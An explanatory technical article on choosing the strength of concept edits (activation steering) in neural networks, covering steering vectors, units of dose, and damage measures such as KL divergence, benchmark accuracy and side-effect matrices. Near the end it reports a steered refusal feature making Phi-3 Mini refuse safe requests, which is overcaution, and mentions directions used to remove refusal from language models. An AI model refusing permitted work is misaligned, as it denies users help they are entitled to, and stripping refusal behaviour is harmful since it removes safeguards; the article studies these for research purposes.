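# Dose-response curves and Pareto frontiers for choosing the strength of a concept edit

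## Editing a concept inside a network and why the strength must be chosen

A concept edit changes a neural network's activations while it runs, but not its weights, so that its output shows more or less of a chosen concept. In language models, this is usually called steering. Researchers have used concept edits to make a chatbot talk about a bridge and to correct an image classifier that mistook a grizzly bear for an otter.

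A weak edit leaves the output unchanged, and a very strong one turns it into nonsense. The strength that works varies between concepts and even between inputs, so it has to be found by measurement.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes on the new list. The lists between the input and the output are called hidden activations. A list of several thousand numbers is a vector with several thousand dimensions, so it has a length and a direction, and we can add another vector to it.

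A network can be split at some layer into two parts. The lower part turns an input into an activation vector h, and the upper part turns h into a prediction. A concept edit replaces h with a different vector and lets the upper part run as usual. The upper part was trained only on activations that the lower part normally produces, which is probably why an edit that moves h a long way tends to produce bad predictions.

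A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all language models are transformers, in which each token has its own activation vector that passes through a stack of blocks. Each block computes something from this vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the token's own vector. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe it as a direct path from the input layer to the output layer that the blocks read from and write to. Someone editing the model can also add a vector partway through the stack. Every later block then receives the sum, with no marker separating the added vector from the rest.

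A language model generates text one token at a time, adding each token to its input before producing the next, and practitioners usually apply the edit at every token position. An edit that pushes the model towards a word can therefore fill the text with that word, which makes the model even more likely to repeat it.

### Where a concept's direction comes from

Simple edits rely on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. If v is the direction for "Eiffel Tower", activations on text about the tower lie further along v than activations on other text, and moving an activation along v should bring the tower into the output. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*,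 Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used both hypotheses to study Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They found the hypotheses useful in practice but acknowledged that neither had been tested much.

The cheapest way to get a direction is to subtract two averages. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate this with the concept "code safety". They run a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious prompts through a model, record the activations at one layer and average each set, which gives μ₊ and μ₋. The steering vector, meaning the direction that the edit will add, is the difference of means:

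v = μ₊ − μ₋

Anything the two sets share, such as the language or layout of the prompts, cancels out. The negative set can contain examples of the opposite concept or random text that lacks the concept.

Another source of directions is a concept probe, a small model trained to predict a concept's value from hidden activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation, w·h, and converts it to a probability. Training adjusts the weights w until the probabilities match a set of labels. These weights form a vector in activation space, which *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, uses directly as a steering vector. Adding w to h always raises the probe's score, but it may do little to the output, because a direction can separate labelled examples very well even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026)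 tests for this difference between predicting a concept and affecting the output. It deletes features the probe relies on, features the model's output is sensitive to, and, as a control, an equal number of features picked at random.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations, and it needs no list of concepts in advance. Its encoder turns h into a very long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds h by adding up one direction per active feature. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token. Features come without names, so people, or more often another language model, label them from the text on which each is most active. For steering, Jørgensen and Hansen take the feature's direction from the decoder,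 since the encoder's weights only have to detect the concept and may also respond to other things.

Researchers have not settled which of these sources gives the best steering vector. Templeton and colleagues compared SAE features with differences of means on seven concepts. The two methods did equally well on two concepts, and on the other five only the SAE feature steered the model usefully. However, they built each difference of means from only one or two examples. Wu and colleagues gave the competing methods 144 training examples per concept and tested 500 concepts at each of four sites in Google's Gemma models. SAE features did worse than differences of means in those tests. Jørgensen and Hansen then used tagged forum posts to help choose and label features. This brought SAE steering nearly level with a light form of fine-tuning, though it still did worse than asking for the concept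 in the prompt. All three groups had to search for a suitable strength before they could compare directions.

### The forms of edit

The most common edit adds a multiple of the steering vector:

h ← h + αv

The multiplier α is the edit's raw strength. Setting α = 0 leaves the network unchanged, and a negative α pushes its activations away from the concept. The edit adds the same vector everywhere, whether or not the concept is already present.

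Clamping holds an SAE feature at a fixed value c. Templeton and colleagues split h into the part that the SAE can rebuild and a leftover error. They change the feature's activation from its current value a to c in the rebuilt part, then put the error back. Because the decoder only adds up directions, everything except the edited feature cancels, and the whole procedure comes to

h ← h + (c − a)v

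where v is the feature's direction. Clamping is therefore addition with a multiplier that adjusts itself to each token. With c = 8, a token on which the feature is silent gets 8v, and a token on which the feature already stands at 5 gets 3v. Plain addition with α = 8 would give 8v to both. Setting c = 0 deletes the feature's contribution, which is the operation that *Decodability is Not Causality* uses.

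Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, found that clamping brought the concept into more answers than adding did, with no loss of fluency, possibly because clamping stops a feature from continuing to climb after earlier tokens have raised it. Louapre notes that Wu and colleagues had found the opposite on Gemma models, so neither method is always better.

Projecting a direction out removes a concept. With v scaled to length one, v·h measures how much of h lies along v, and the edit subtracts that part:

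h ← h − (v·h)v

*AbsTopK* (2025), a paper on SAE design, multiplies the subtracted term by α, so that α = 0.5 removes half of the component and α = 1 removes all of it. It applies the edit at every layer, which keeps later blocks from adding the direction back. Unlike addition, projection has a natural stopping point at α = 1, because the component changes sign beyond it. Full removal can still do harm, since any other concept whose direction overlaps with v loses the overlapping part.

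Concept edits in classifiers are usually guided by a probe, which gives each input its own edit instead of adding a fixed vector. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) trains the probe on a small set of examples with concept labels. A user then specifies the correct concept values for an input. For example, a doctor might mark on a chest X-ray that edema is present. The method searches for an activation close to the original from which the probe predicts those values, and the upper part of the network computes a new prediction from it. In the paper's simplest illustration, correcting concepts such as "fierce" and "timid" changes the prediction from "otter" to "grizzly bear". The edit still has a strength, set by a weight in the search that balances matching the user's concept values against staying close to the original activation.

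### Too little, enough and too much

In May 2024 Anthropic put a version of Claude 3 Sonnet online that kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes spoke as if it were the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had produced that behaviour by clamping one SAE feature to 10 times its highest observed activation. They report that at around 100 times the highest activation, a model typically produces nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

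Louapre tried to reproduce the effect in a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge. The vector came from a single SAE feature near the middle of the network. Two prompts at three strengths show the difficulty:

| Prompt | α = 0 | α = 8 | α = 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Who are you?" | Introduces itself as Llama, an AI model | Presents itself as a large metal structure | Repetitive gibberish |
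| Ideas for starting a business | An ordinary list of business ideas | No obvious effect | A clear mention of the Eiffel Tower |

A strength of 8 is enough for the question about identity but too little for the question about business. At 11, the business answer mentions the tower, but the identity answer is incoherent. At higher strengths, the model prints strings like "E E E E E". Choosing a strength using only one of these prompts would therefore give a value that fails on the other. Over a larger set of prompts, Louapre found only a narrow band of workable values.

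An evaluator therefore needs to test many prompts at many strengths, which soon produces thousands of answers. These are usually scored by a judge model, a language model that grades another model's outputs. Wu and colleagues use one to score each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: how well it incorporates the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. For the concept score, Louapre tells the judge to ignore grammar and logical coherence. This separates the wanted change from the harm, so a garbled answer that repeatedly mentions the Eiffel Tower can score high on concept and low on fluency.

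Judge models make mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that plainly matched the concept but received a concept score of 0. They also ran a small trial with Danish students, who tended to give somewhat higher scores than the judge on some questions, though the trial gave no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another. If a judge is equally strict at every strength, the comparison between strengths remains valid, but the absolute scores are less reliable.

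### One number moves both the effect and the harm

The intended effect of an edit is how much it changes the output in the way it was meant to. For the Eiffel Tower edit, this is how often and how well the answers bring in the tower. A side effect is any other change in the output. Some are harmless, such as a slightly different choice of words. Damage is a side effect that makes the model worse, such as an answer that ignores the question, garbled text, or, in a classifier, lower accuracy on images it used to get right. Which changes count as damage depends on the purpose of the edit. An edit that makes a model call itself a large metal structure succeeds as a comic demonstration, but in a travel assistant meant to mention Paris more often, it produces a false answer.

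The intended effect and the damage both depend on the edit strength α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that the behaviour does not appear if the strength is too low, and that the model's performance degrades beyond repair if it is too high. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage".

A line of algebra shows part of the reason. Let u be the direction of some other concept, one that the edit should leave alone. After the edit, the amount of that concept in the activation is

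u·(h + αv) = u·h + α(u·v)

If u and v were exactly at right angles, u·v would be zero and the other concept would not move. Under superposition the directions are only nearly at right angles, so the edit slightly shifts many other concepts, each in proportion to α. Halving α halves both the wanted and unwanted shifts, so changing α cannot improve the ratio between them at the edited layer, though a cleaner direction v would. The later layers are not linear, so this algebra does not determine how much of each shift reaches the output.

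The strength therefore has to be chosen by measurement. In a strength sweep, the evaluator runs the same prompts or images at a series of strengths, starting from zero, and records the intended effect and the damage at each one. This gives one curve for effect and one for damage, both plotted against strength. The evaluator needs both because the effect curve alone gives no reason to stop raising α while the effect is still growing, and the damage curve alone gives no reason to raise it above zero. The evaluator then picks an operating point, which is the combination of strength and layer to use. The layer is part of the choice because a concept can have usable directions at several depths. Louapre, for example, found Eiffel Tower features in Llama 3.1 8B from layer 3 to layer 27.

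## How the strength of an edit is measured

Evaluators often use the raw multiplier α as the unit on the horizontal axis of a strength sweep. This works as long as the steering vector, layer and model stay the same. Louapre's α = 11 was a stronger edit than α = 8 because nothing else had changed. With another vector, layer or model, the same α can produce a very different edit.

### Why raw multipliers don't compare

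In h ← h + αv, the size of the change is α times the length of v. A difference of means can have any length, so the same α makes a larger change for one concept than for another. Scaling v to length one fixes this by making α the size of the change. But activations also differ in length. Every block adds to the residual stream, so activations tend to get longer with depth, and some model families have much longer activations than others. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), which compares several kinds of steering vector, notes that a fixed α would be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

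Comparing models by raw multiplier can produce false findings. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With raw vectors and a raw multiplier, the effect rose steadily with model size, as if larger models were easier to steer. But the raw vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size, so each model had received a different dose. When they scaled the edit to the activation's length and chose the layer and strength on a separate set of concepts, the trend was no longer significant, though a moderate rise with size remained possible. A stricter measure of the effect also removed the trend, so units were only part of the problem.

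### Units based on the concept

One alternative is to measure the dose against the concept's normal range. Templeton and colleagues did this when they clamped the bridge feature to 10 times its highest observed activation. On this scale, 1 is the feature's highest observed activation on real text, and anything above 1 is outside the observed range.

A feature's maximum activation comes from a single extreme example, and it can only go up as researchers collect more text. This unit also doesn't measure the edit's size relative to the rest of the activation vector. Suppose two inactive features have maximum activations of 5 and 1, and both have directions of length one. Clamping each to 10 times its maximum adds a vector of length 50 for the first feature and 10 for the second. If the original activation vector has length 40, the first edit is larger than that vector and the second is a quarter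 of its size.

For a steering vector without an SAE feature, the strength of an edit can be measured in units of the distance between two groups of examples. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, made models switch between languages by moving their activations along a language direction. The multiplier α is in units of the average gap between the two languages, so α = 1 moves an activation as far as a change of language normally would. In one small Qwen model, α = 2 at layer 18 cut the share of Chinese characters in the output from 0.890 to 0.003.

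An edit can be modest relative to the whole activation and still be extreme for the concept. For this reason, *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of steering a vision-language model's hazard assessments, did not use the activation's length as its unit of strength. Activations at the chosen layers were about 244 to 391 long, while the concept directions were only 33 to 59 long. An edit of one full activation length would therefore have been about seven times as large as any contrast in the data, enough to produce garbled text.

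Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, set the chosen SAE feature to α times the largest feature activation at the current token, so any α above 1 makes it the dominant feature. They scale by token because a constant value can have drastically different effects on different tokens. They say α still has to be tuned for each method and model and can't be used to compare methods, so they compare methods by how far the edit moved the activation.

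### Relative strength

Relative strength is the size of the change divided by the size of the original activation:

ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

Here h′ is the edited activation and the double bars mean length. The formula uses only the activation before and after the edit, so it applies to every form of edit, including methods that rotate an activation or blend it with another one and so have no additive multiplier to compare. For a steering vector v of length one, adding αv has a relative strength of |α|/‖h‖. Projecting v out completely has a relative strength of |v·h|/‖h‖, which is the length of the removed part divided by the length of the original activation.

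In an invented example, we scale a steering vector of length one by α = 20 and add it at right angles to two activations, one of length 40 and the other of length 100. In each case, the old activation and the added vector form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, so the activation rotates by arctan(ρ) and its new length is √(‖h‖² + α²).

| | Original length 40 | Original length 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
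| Relative strength | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Rotation | about 27° | about 11° |
| New length | 44.7 | 102.0 |

The same raw edit is two and a half times as strong in the first case. α would have to be 50 to rotate the longer activation by 27° as well.

Papers differ in which activation length they divide by. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses each token's own activation and sweeps relative strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly multiplies the strength by the activation's length at each location in the generated image, because one strength did not suit all objects. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) sweeps α and also reports the strength relative to the layer's average activation length at each operating point. An average is easier to work with, but a token with an unusually short activation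 then gets a higher relative strength than the one reported.

Relative strength doesn't depend on an edit's direction, so edits of equal relative strength can have different effects. Srivastav replaced the language direction with a random one and kept the size of the edit the same. At layer 18 with α = 5, the language direction raised the share of Chinese characters to 0.994, while the random direction reached 0.027. Matching relative strength still allows a fair comparison of directions. Srivastav compared a difference of means with a direction from principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which activations vary. At matched relative strength, the difference of means switched English to Chinese in 11.2% of cases, and the principal component direction did so in 24.5%.

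### Separating angle from length

Relative strength also doesn't distinguish between rotating an activation and lengthening it. If the steering vector in the example pointed the same way as the activation of length 40, adding it would increase the length to 60 without any rotation, and the relative strength would still be 0.5. Transformers usually rescale activations to a standard size before passing them to each block, which removes much of a pure change in length. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports results consistent with earlier evidence that changing an activation's direction affects behaviour far more than a comparable change in its length.

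Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, therefore replace the single strength with two numbers. The first, γ, is the cosine of the angle between the edited activation and the steering vector. It is 0 at right angles and 1 when the two point the same way. The second, β, is the new length divided by the old one. With v scaled to length one, and n a unit vector at right angles to v in the plane that contains v and h, the edit is

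h′ = β‖h‖(γv + √(1 − γ²) n)

In the invented example, plain addition gives γ = 0.45 and β = 1.12 for the shorter activation, and γ = 0.20 and β = 1.02 for the longer one. One value of α has set four numbers, none of which the evaluator chose. Aparin and Gaintseva compare six edits that differ in what they hold constant:

| Edit | Same for every token | Activation length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain addition | Added vector | Changes |
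| Addition, then rescaling | Added vector, before rescaling | Stays the same |
| Matched addition | Final γ | Changes |
| Spherical steering | Final γ | Stays the same |
| Additive spherical steering | Angle of rotation, up to full alignment | Stays the same |
| Spherical steering with scaling | Final γ | Multiplied by a chosen β |

These edits were tested on seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given only an activation's direction detected the concepts about as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only its length did little better than guessing. This suggests that the models encode these concepts in the direction of their activations.

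The activation's length still affected the damage. At γ = 0.7, a strong edit, increasing the length by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The scores for the intended effect stayed within about 2.5 percentage points. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation can hold both the concept and the rest of the context, but did not test this directly. They edited only one layer per model, three quarters of the way through the network, and tried only four values of β.

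The two-number account describes an edit better than relative strength does, but it needs a single fixed direction v. An edit guided by a probe for many concepts has no such direction, because it moves each input in a different direction.

### The strength of a probe-guided edit

To edit an activation, Laguna and colleagues search for the h′ that minimises

λ · L(q(h′), c′) + d(h, h′)

Here c′ is the user's concept values, q is the concept probe, and L is the probe loss, which is large when the probe's predictions differ from c′. The distance d is usually the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The weight λ is the strength of the edit, and at λ = 0 the activation does not change.

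λ is not the size of the edit. Suppose a linear probe for one concept has weights of length 5 and currently gives the concept a probability of 0.1, and the user asks for 1. With the usual cross-entropy loss, moving the activation a small distance along the weights lowers the loss at a rate of 5(1 − p), where p is the current probability. The move pays off only while λ · 5(1 − p) is greater than 1, which gives these invented results:

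| λ | Probability after the edit | Distance moved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 1.6 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 3.2 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The weakest setting has no effect. From 0.4 to 3.2, λ grows eightfold while the distance slightly more than doubles. A probe with a longer weight vector would give different numbers, and an input for which the probe already predicted 0.95 would not move at any of these settings. The same λ can therefore produce different doses for different probes and inputs. An evaluator can still compute the relative strength of each edit after the search finishes.

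Laguna and colleagues varied λ over these same five values, from 0.2 to 3.2, in two experiments. One used synthetic tables of numbers and a small network. The other used Animals with Attributes 2, which has 37,322 images of 50 animal species with 85 yes-or-no attributes, and an image classifier that had not been trained for concept edits. They replaced the probe's predictions with the true values for increasing numbers of concepts and plotted the classifier's performance against that number, with a separate curve for each λ. One of their measures was AUROC, which shows how well a classifier ranks examples of a class above other examples (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

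Higher λ gave more effective edits in both experiments, and on the animal images every value of λ helped. Laguna and colleagues expected this, because the concept values were correct and λ controls how closely the edit follows them. If the values were wrong, a high λ would make the edit follow them just as closely. Even with correct values, edits to the original chest X-ray classifier did not improve its predictions until the researchers had fine-tuned it to respond to edits.

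They also checked whether the edited activations still looked normal by plotting a batch of synthetic examples along the two directions in which activations varied most. At λ = 0.2 the edited activations mostly stayed close to the originals, but at λ = 0.4 many lay outside the region the originals occupied. Their experiments use λ = 0.8 unless they state otherwise, which is twice the value at which the shift was already visible on the synthetic data. They chose 0.8 as an average case, without tuning. Performance still kept improving at higher λ, so leaving the normal range did not cancel the benefit of correct concept values in that test.

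The choice of distance can also affect how well an edit works. Laguna and colleagues repeated their experiments with cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the old and new activations. Edits to the original classifiers became visibly less effective on the synthetic and animal data, and on the animal images they slightly lowered AUROC. After fine-tuning, the edits worked equally well with either distance. Because cosine distance ignores changes in length and never exceeds 2, a value of λ chosen for Euclidean distance has a different meaning under cosine distance.

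### Harm that the λ curves leave out

All these curves show average performance when the user supplies true concept values. They don't show what happens to outputs that should have stayed the same, or how many predictions were right before the edit and wrong after it, since an average can rise while some predictions get worse.

Later studies measure this kind of harm, mostly in concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers with a built-in layer of named concepts. A user can overwrite a concept's value directly, without a probe or a search. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define harm as the rise in average prediction loss after a correction. They found that even setting concepts to their true values can make predictions worse, particularly when the user corrects some concepts and leaves others wrong.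 The number of corrected concepts is therefore a kind of dose, and correcting more of them does not always improve predictions.

Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, average increases in loss (harm) separately from decreases (useful gain) so that the two do not cancel out. They also multiply the change that a correction makes to the classifier's output scores by an adjustable factor, which controls strength at the output. In breast-ultrasound models, a training method that reduced harm reduced useful gain even more in all 21 comparisons. A model can therefore look safer only because it responds less to every correction, much as it would at a lower strength.

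*Intervening in Black Box* (2025) comes closer to the setting of Laguna and colleagues, since it intervenes on ordinary classifiers and reports the change in accuracy on classes it did not intervene on. No one seems to have published a curve of harm against λ for probe-guided edits, so the benefit of raising λ is better documented than the harm.

### When the strength varies from token to token

In a language model, even plain addition gives different tokens different doses, because the tokens' activations differ in length and direction. Aparin and Gaintseva found that activation lengths vary fairly little in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but much more in Gemma models. In Llama and Qwen, the first token of a prompt has an unusual length, which can distort an average over a short prompt.

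Some edits vary the strength on purpose. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations with and without an instruction such as a request for flattery. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. To imitate this, they trained a small function g that reads each activation and sets a multiplier for that token:

h ← h + α · g(h) · v

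The global α still scales the whole edit, but the dose at each token is α · g(h), and g(h) can be zero. Two edits with the same α and the same vector can therefore differ in their dose at each token and in how many tokens they affect. Other methods choose each token's multiplier so that every token ends up with the same amount of the concept, which means the dose can vary between tokens.

Averaging the relative strength over all tokens doesn't solve the problem, because two edits with the same average can change the activations differently. Suppose one edit has a relative strength of 0.1 at every token, and another has 1 at every tenth token and 0 at the rest, so both average 0.1. If each added vector is at right angles to the activation, the first edit turns every activation by about 6°, while the second turns every tenth activation by 45° and doesn't change the others.

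## How damage is measured and where limits are set

Damage is harder to define than dose. Published studies measure damage by how far the model's predictions shift, how good its text is, how many benchmark questions it answers correctly, or how much its other behaviours change. An edit can pass any one of these checks and fail the others.

### Shift in the model's predictions

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p comes from the unedited model and q from the edited one, then

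KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x))

where the sum runs over all tokens x. It is zero if the edit changes nothing, and it has no upper limit. Swapping p and q gives a different number, so the order matters.

Suppose only two tokens are possible. An edit that lowers the probability of one of them from 0.90 to 0.72 has a KL of about 0.1, and so does an edit that lowers it from 0.50 to 0.29. The first edit leaves the most likely token unchanged, while the second starts with two equally likely tokens and makes one clearly more likely than the other.

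KL takes little compute, needs no judge model or answer key, and detects shifts too small to change any answer, but it counts wanted and unwanted changes alike. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses a similar quantity, the summed absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities, to find SAE features that have an effect, and discards those scoring below 0.01. KL therefore measures side effects only on prompts where the output should stay the same.

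A small divergence at one position can also be misleading, because the expected divergences at each token add up over the whole answer. At 0.02 per token, a 200-token answer has an expected total divergence of 4.

Cross-entropy compares the edited model's predictions with real text instead of with the unedited model's predictions. It is the average of −ln(probability), using the probability the model assigns to each actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to that average, so a 20% rise in perplexity is a rise of 0.18 in cross-entropy. Because the model predicts each token from existing text, this measure misses errors that build up when a model generates text from its own earlier output.

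### Text quality

A coherence score from a judge model covers the edited model's own output, but its meaning depends on the judge's instructions. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-point scale that covers clarity, organisation and word choice, and gives the lowest score to answers that ignore the task. A judge told to look only at grammar would score an off-topic answer much higher.

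Automatic checks take fewer resources. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, accept a strength only if the edited model's text has at most 20% higher perplexity under the unedited model and a unique-content ratio of at least 0.3. The ratio catches repetition, such as the endless "E E E E E" that Louapre saw, which perplexity alone could miss because a repeated token soon becomes easy to predict.

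None of these checks test whether the text is true, so a model can score well on all of them while claiming to be a large metal structure.

### Benchmark accuracy

Benchmarks have known right answers, so they can reveal mistakes in fluent answers. Sprejer and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, to study Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. When a user types a request such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates examples with and without that behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and chooses values for those features.

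The study combined 14 such requests with 171 questions, three per subject, and asked two Llama models to reason before answering. A judge model scored behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5. The models received only the question in the control condition, and both the question and the request in the prompting condition.

| Model and measure | Control | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
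| 8B: behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B: coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 8B: MMLU accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B: behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B: coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 70B: MMLU accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer beat prompting on the behaviour it was meant to produce, but its accuracy on the 8B model was 46%, about 18 points below the control, while prompting scored 66%. Accuracy also varied widely between requests, with 60.8% for "concise" and 24.7% for "educational", which is about what guessing among four options would give.

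These losses don't show how much knowledge the edit destroyed, because Sprejer and colleagues counted any answer without the required tag as wrong, even if it was correct. Reporting missing tags separately would help distinguish lost knowledge from formatting failures. The researchers also tested only the tool's default strength, so a weaker edit might have kept most of the behaviour with smaller losses.

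Coherence was a poor substitute for accuracy. Across individual answers, the two correlated at about 0.30 on both models, so coherence accounted for only about 9% of the variation in accuracy. Incoherent answers were wrong more often, but many coherent ones were wrong too.

A benchmark score can also fall for reasons unrelated to the concept. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified a refusal feature in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. The model refused more unsafe requests, but it also refused more safe ones and did worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning. It refused none of the benchmark questions, and steering an unrelated feature caused similar losses. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value, whatever the feature represents. An evaluator can check for this by repeating the benchmark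 with an unrelated or random direction at the same relative strength.

### Changes in other behaviours

Benchmarks barely measure tone, caution or willingness to help. Ong and colleagues measured side effects of this kind by steering one behaviour at a time and scoring 67 behaviours, including conciseness, empathy, use of analogies and strictness about refusing. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B on 96 prompts, ranging from coding requests to angry complaints.

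For each steered behaviour, they first found the widest range of strengths that passed their two text checks. They then generated four answers per prompt at each of five strengths across that range, and a judge model scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to score against strength. They multiplied the average slope by the width of the range to get one cell of the cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

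Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, after a correction for the thousands of tests. That comes to about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Some of the largest, all on Gemma-3-4B, were:

| Steered behaviour | Measured behaviour | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear explanation of policies | Initiative | +1.09 |
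| Minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Security hardening | Initiative | +0.92 |
| Use of analogies | Simplicity for novices | +0.89 |
| Clear explanation of policies | Punchy copywriting | −0.89 |

These changes are measured across the whole range from suppressing a behaviour to amplifying it, so an edit that starts from zero would produce roughly half as much change. Even so, all of these side effects appeared at strengths that had passed the text checks, so good text is no evidence that other behaviours are unchanged.

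The matrix of side effects isn't symmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. The similarity between two steering vectors' directions is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so the check some evaluators use to look for side effects can't work for such pairs. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and similarity to the refusal direction did not predict the effect on refusal.

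A single trade-off, between elaborate and terse answers, accounts for about 64% of the matrix's variance. Many of the side effects are therefore changes in how much the model says, and a user may not mind some of them. Safety behaviours such as detecting harmful intent are worth checking separately, because on the Gemma models they mostly fell outside this pattern.

The sizes of the side effects are less certain than the overall pattern. A second judge model ranked the answers it rescored almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement reached the preset standard on only four. Averaging slopes over prompts can also hide a behaviour that rises on some prompts and falls on others. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points in a small control test, so the side effects were not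 just caused by disturbing the activations.

Few evaluators can score 67 behaviours at every strength. Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect depended much more on the measured behaviour than on the steered one. A short list of sensitive behaviours would therefore catch many of the large effects. They also predicted the direction of side effects from unedited text, and were right for 68% to 78% of the effects they predicted to be largest.

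Another method counts changes inside the network. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 SAE features in each of four models and counted how many features at a later layer changed by more than 0.05. Dividing that count by the size of the change in the model's output scores gives a side-effect rate that is fairer to strong edits. But the divisor includes unwanted output changes, so an edit that scrambles the output could have a low side-effect rate. The count also gives every feature equal weight, whether or not it affects the answer.

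### The same checks in a classifier

A classifier produces no text to judge, but the other measures still apply. KL is computed between its class probabilities before and after the edit, and accuracy is measured as usual. In place of the cross-effect matrix, an evaluator builds a table of concept readings by editing one concept, running probes for all the others, and recording how far each reading moves.

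The probe that guided the edit is a poor choice for this check. In their search, Laguna and colleagues also try to match the concept values that the user left alone, so the probe's other readings tend to stay the same even if the activation has changed in ways the probe can't detect. A separately trained probe, preferably at a later layer, gives a more independent check. Ong and colleagues similarly read behaviours four or five layers after the edit.

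Editing one concept should change the readings for some others. If a user corrects an animal's "has wings" to false, the reading for "flies" should probably fall too. The evaluator therefore needs to list in advance which concepts may change and which should not.

The same applies to predictions. Correcting "has wings" should not change the label of an animal whose wings the classifier had already read correctly. It helps to count such changes in both directions. In an invented test on 1,000 images:

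| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right before the edit | 780 | 20 |
| Wrong before the edit | 60 | 140 |

The edit raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, but it also makes 20 of the 800 previously correct predictions (2.5%) wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on the images, since missing a tumour is worse than confusing two species of deer.

The evaluator should also fix the set of test items before applying the edit, because the edit can otherwise change which items are counted. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) studied whether language models follow a document in the prompt when it contradicts what they have memorised. Their original score left out answers that didn't clearly choose either source, but the edit changed how many answers were unclear. Scoring all the original questions instead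 changed one estimated effect from −0.040 to −0.162 and removed a false bump from the dose-response curve.

### Where damage limits come from

A damage limit turns these measurements into a decision about how much damage is too much. The limit of 0.1 on KL goes back to Arditi and colleagues (2024), who used it to screen candidate directions for removing refusal from language models. Gupta and Gupta adopted it for a direction that makes Qwen2.5-1.5B follow the document more often. They measured KL at the edited position and compared the direction with random ones of equal length:

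| α | KL, document direction | KL, random directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| 25 | 0.117 | 0.065 |
| 30 | 0.170 | 0.095 |
| 40 | 0.303 | 0.181 |

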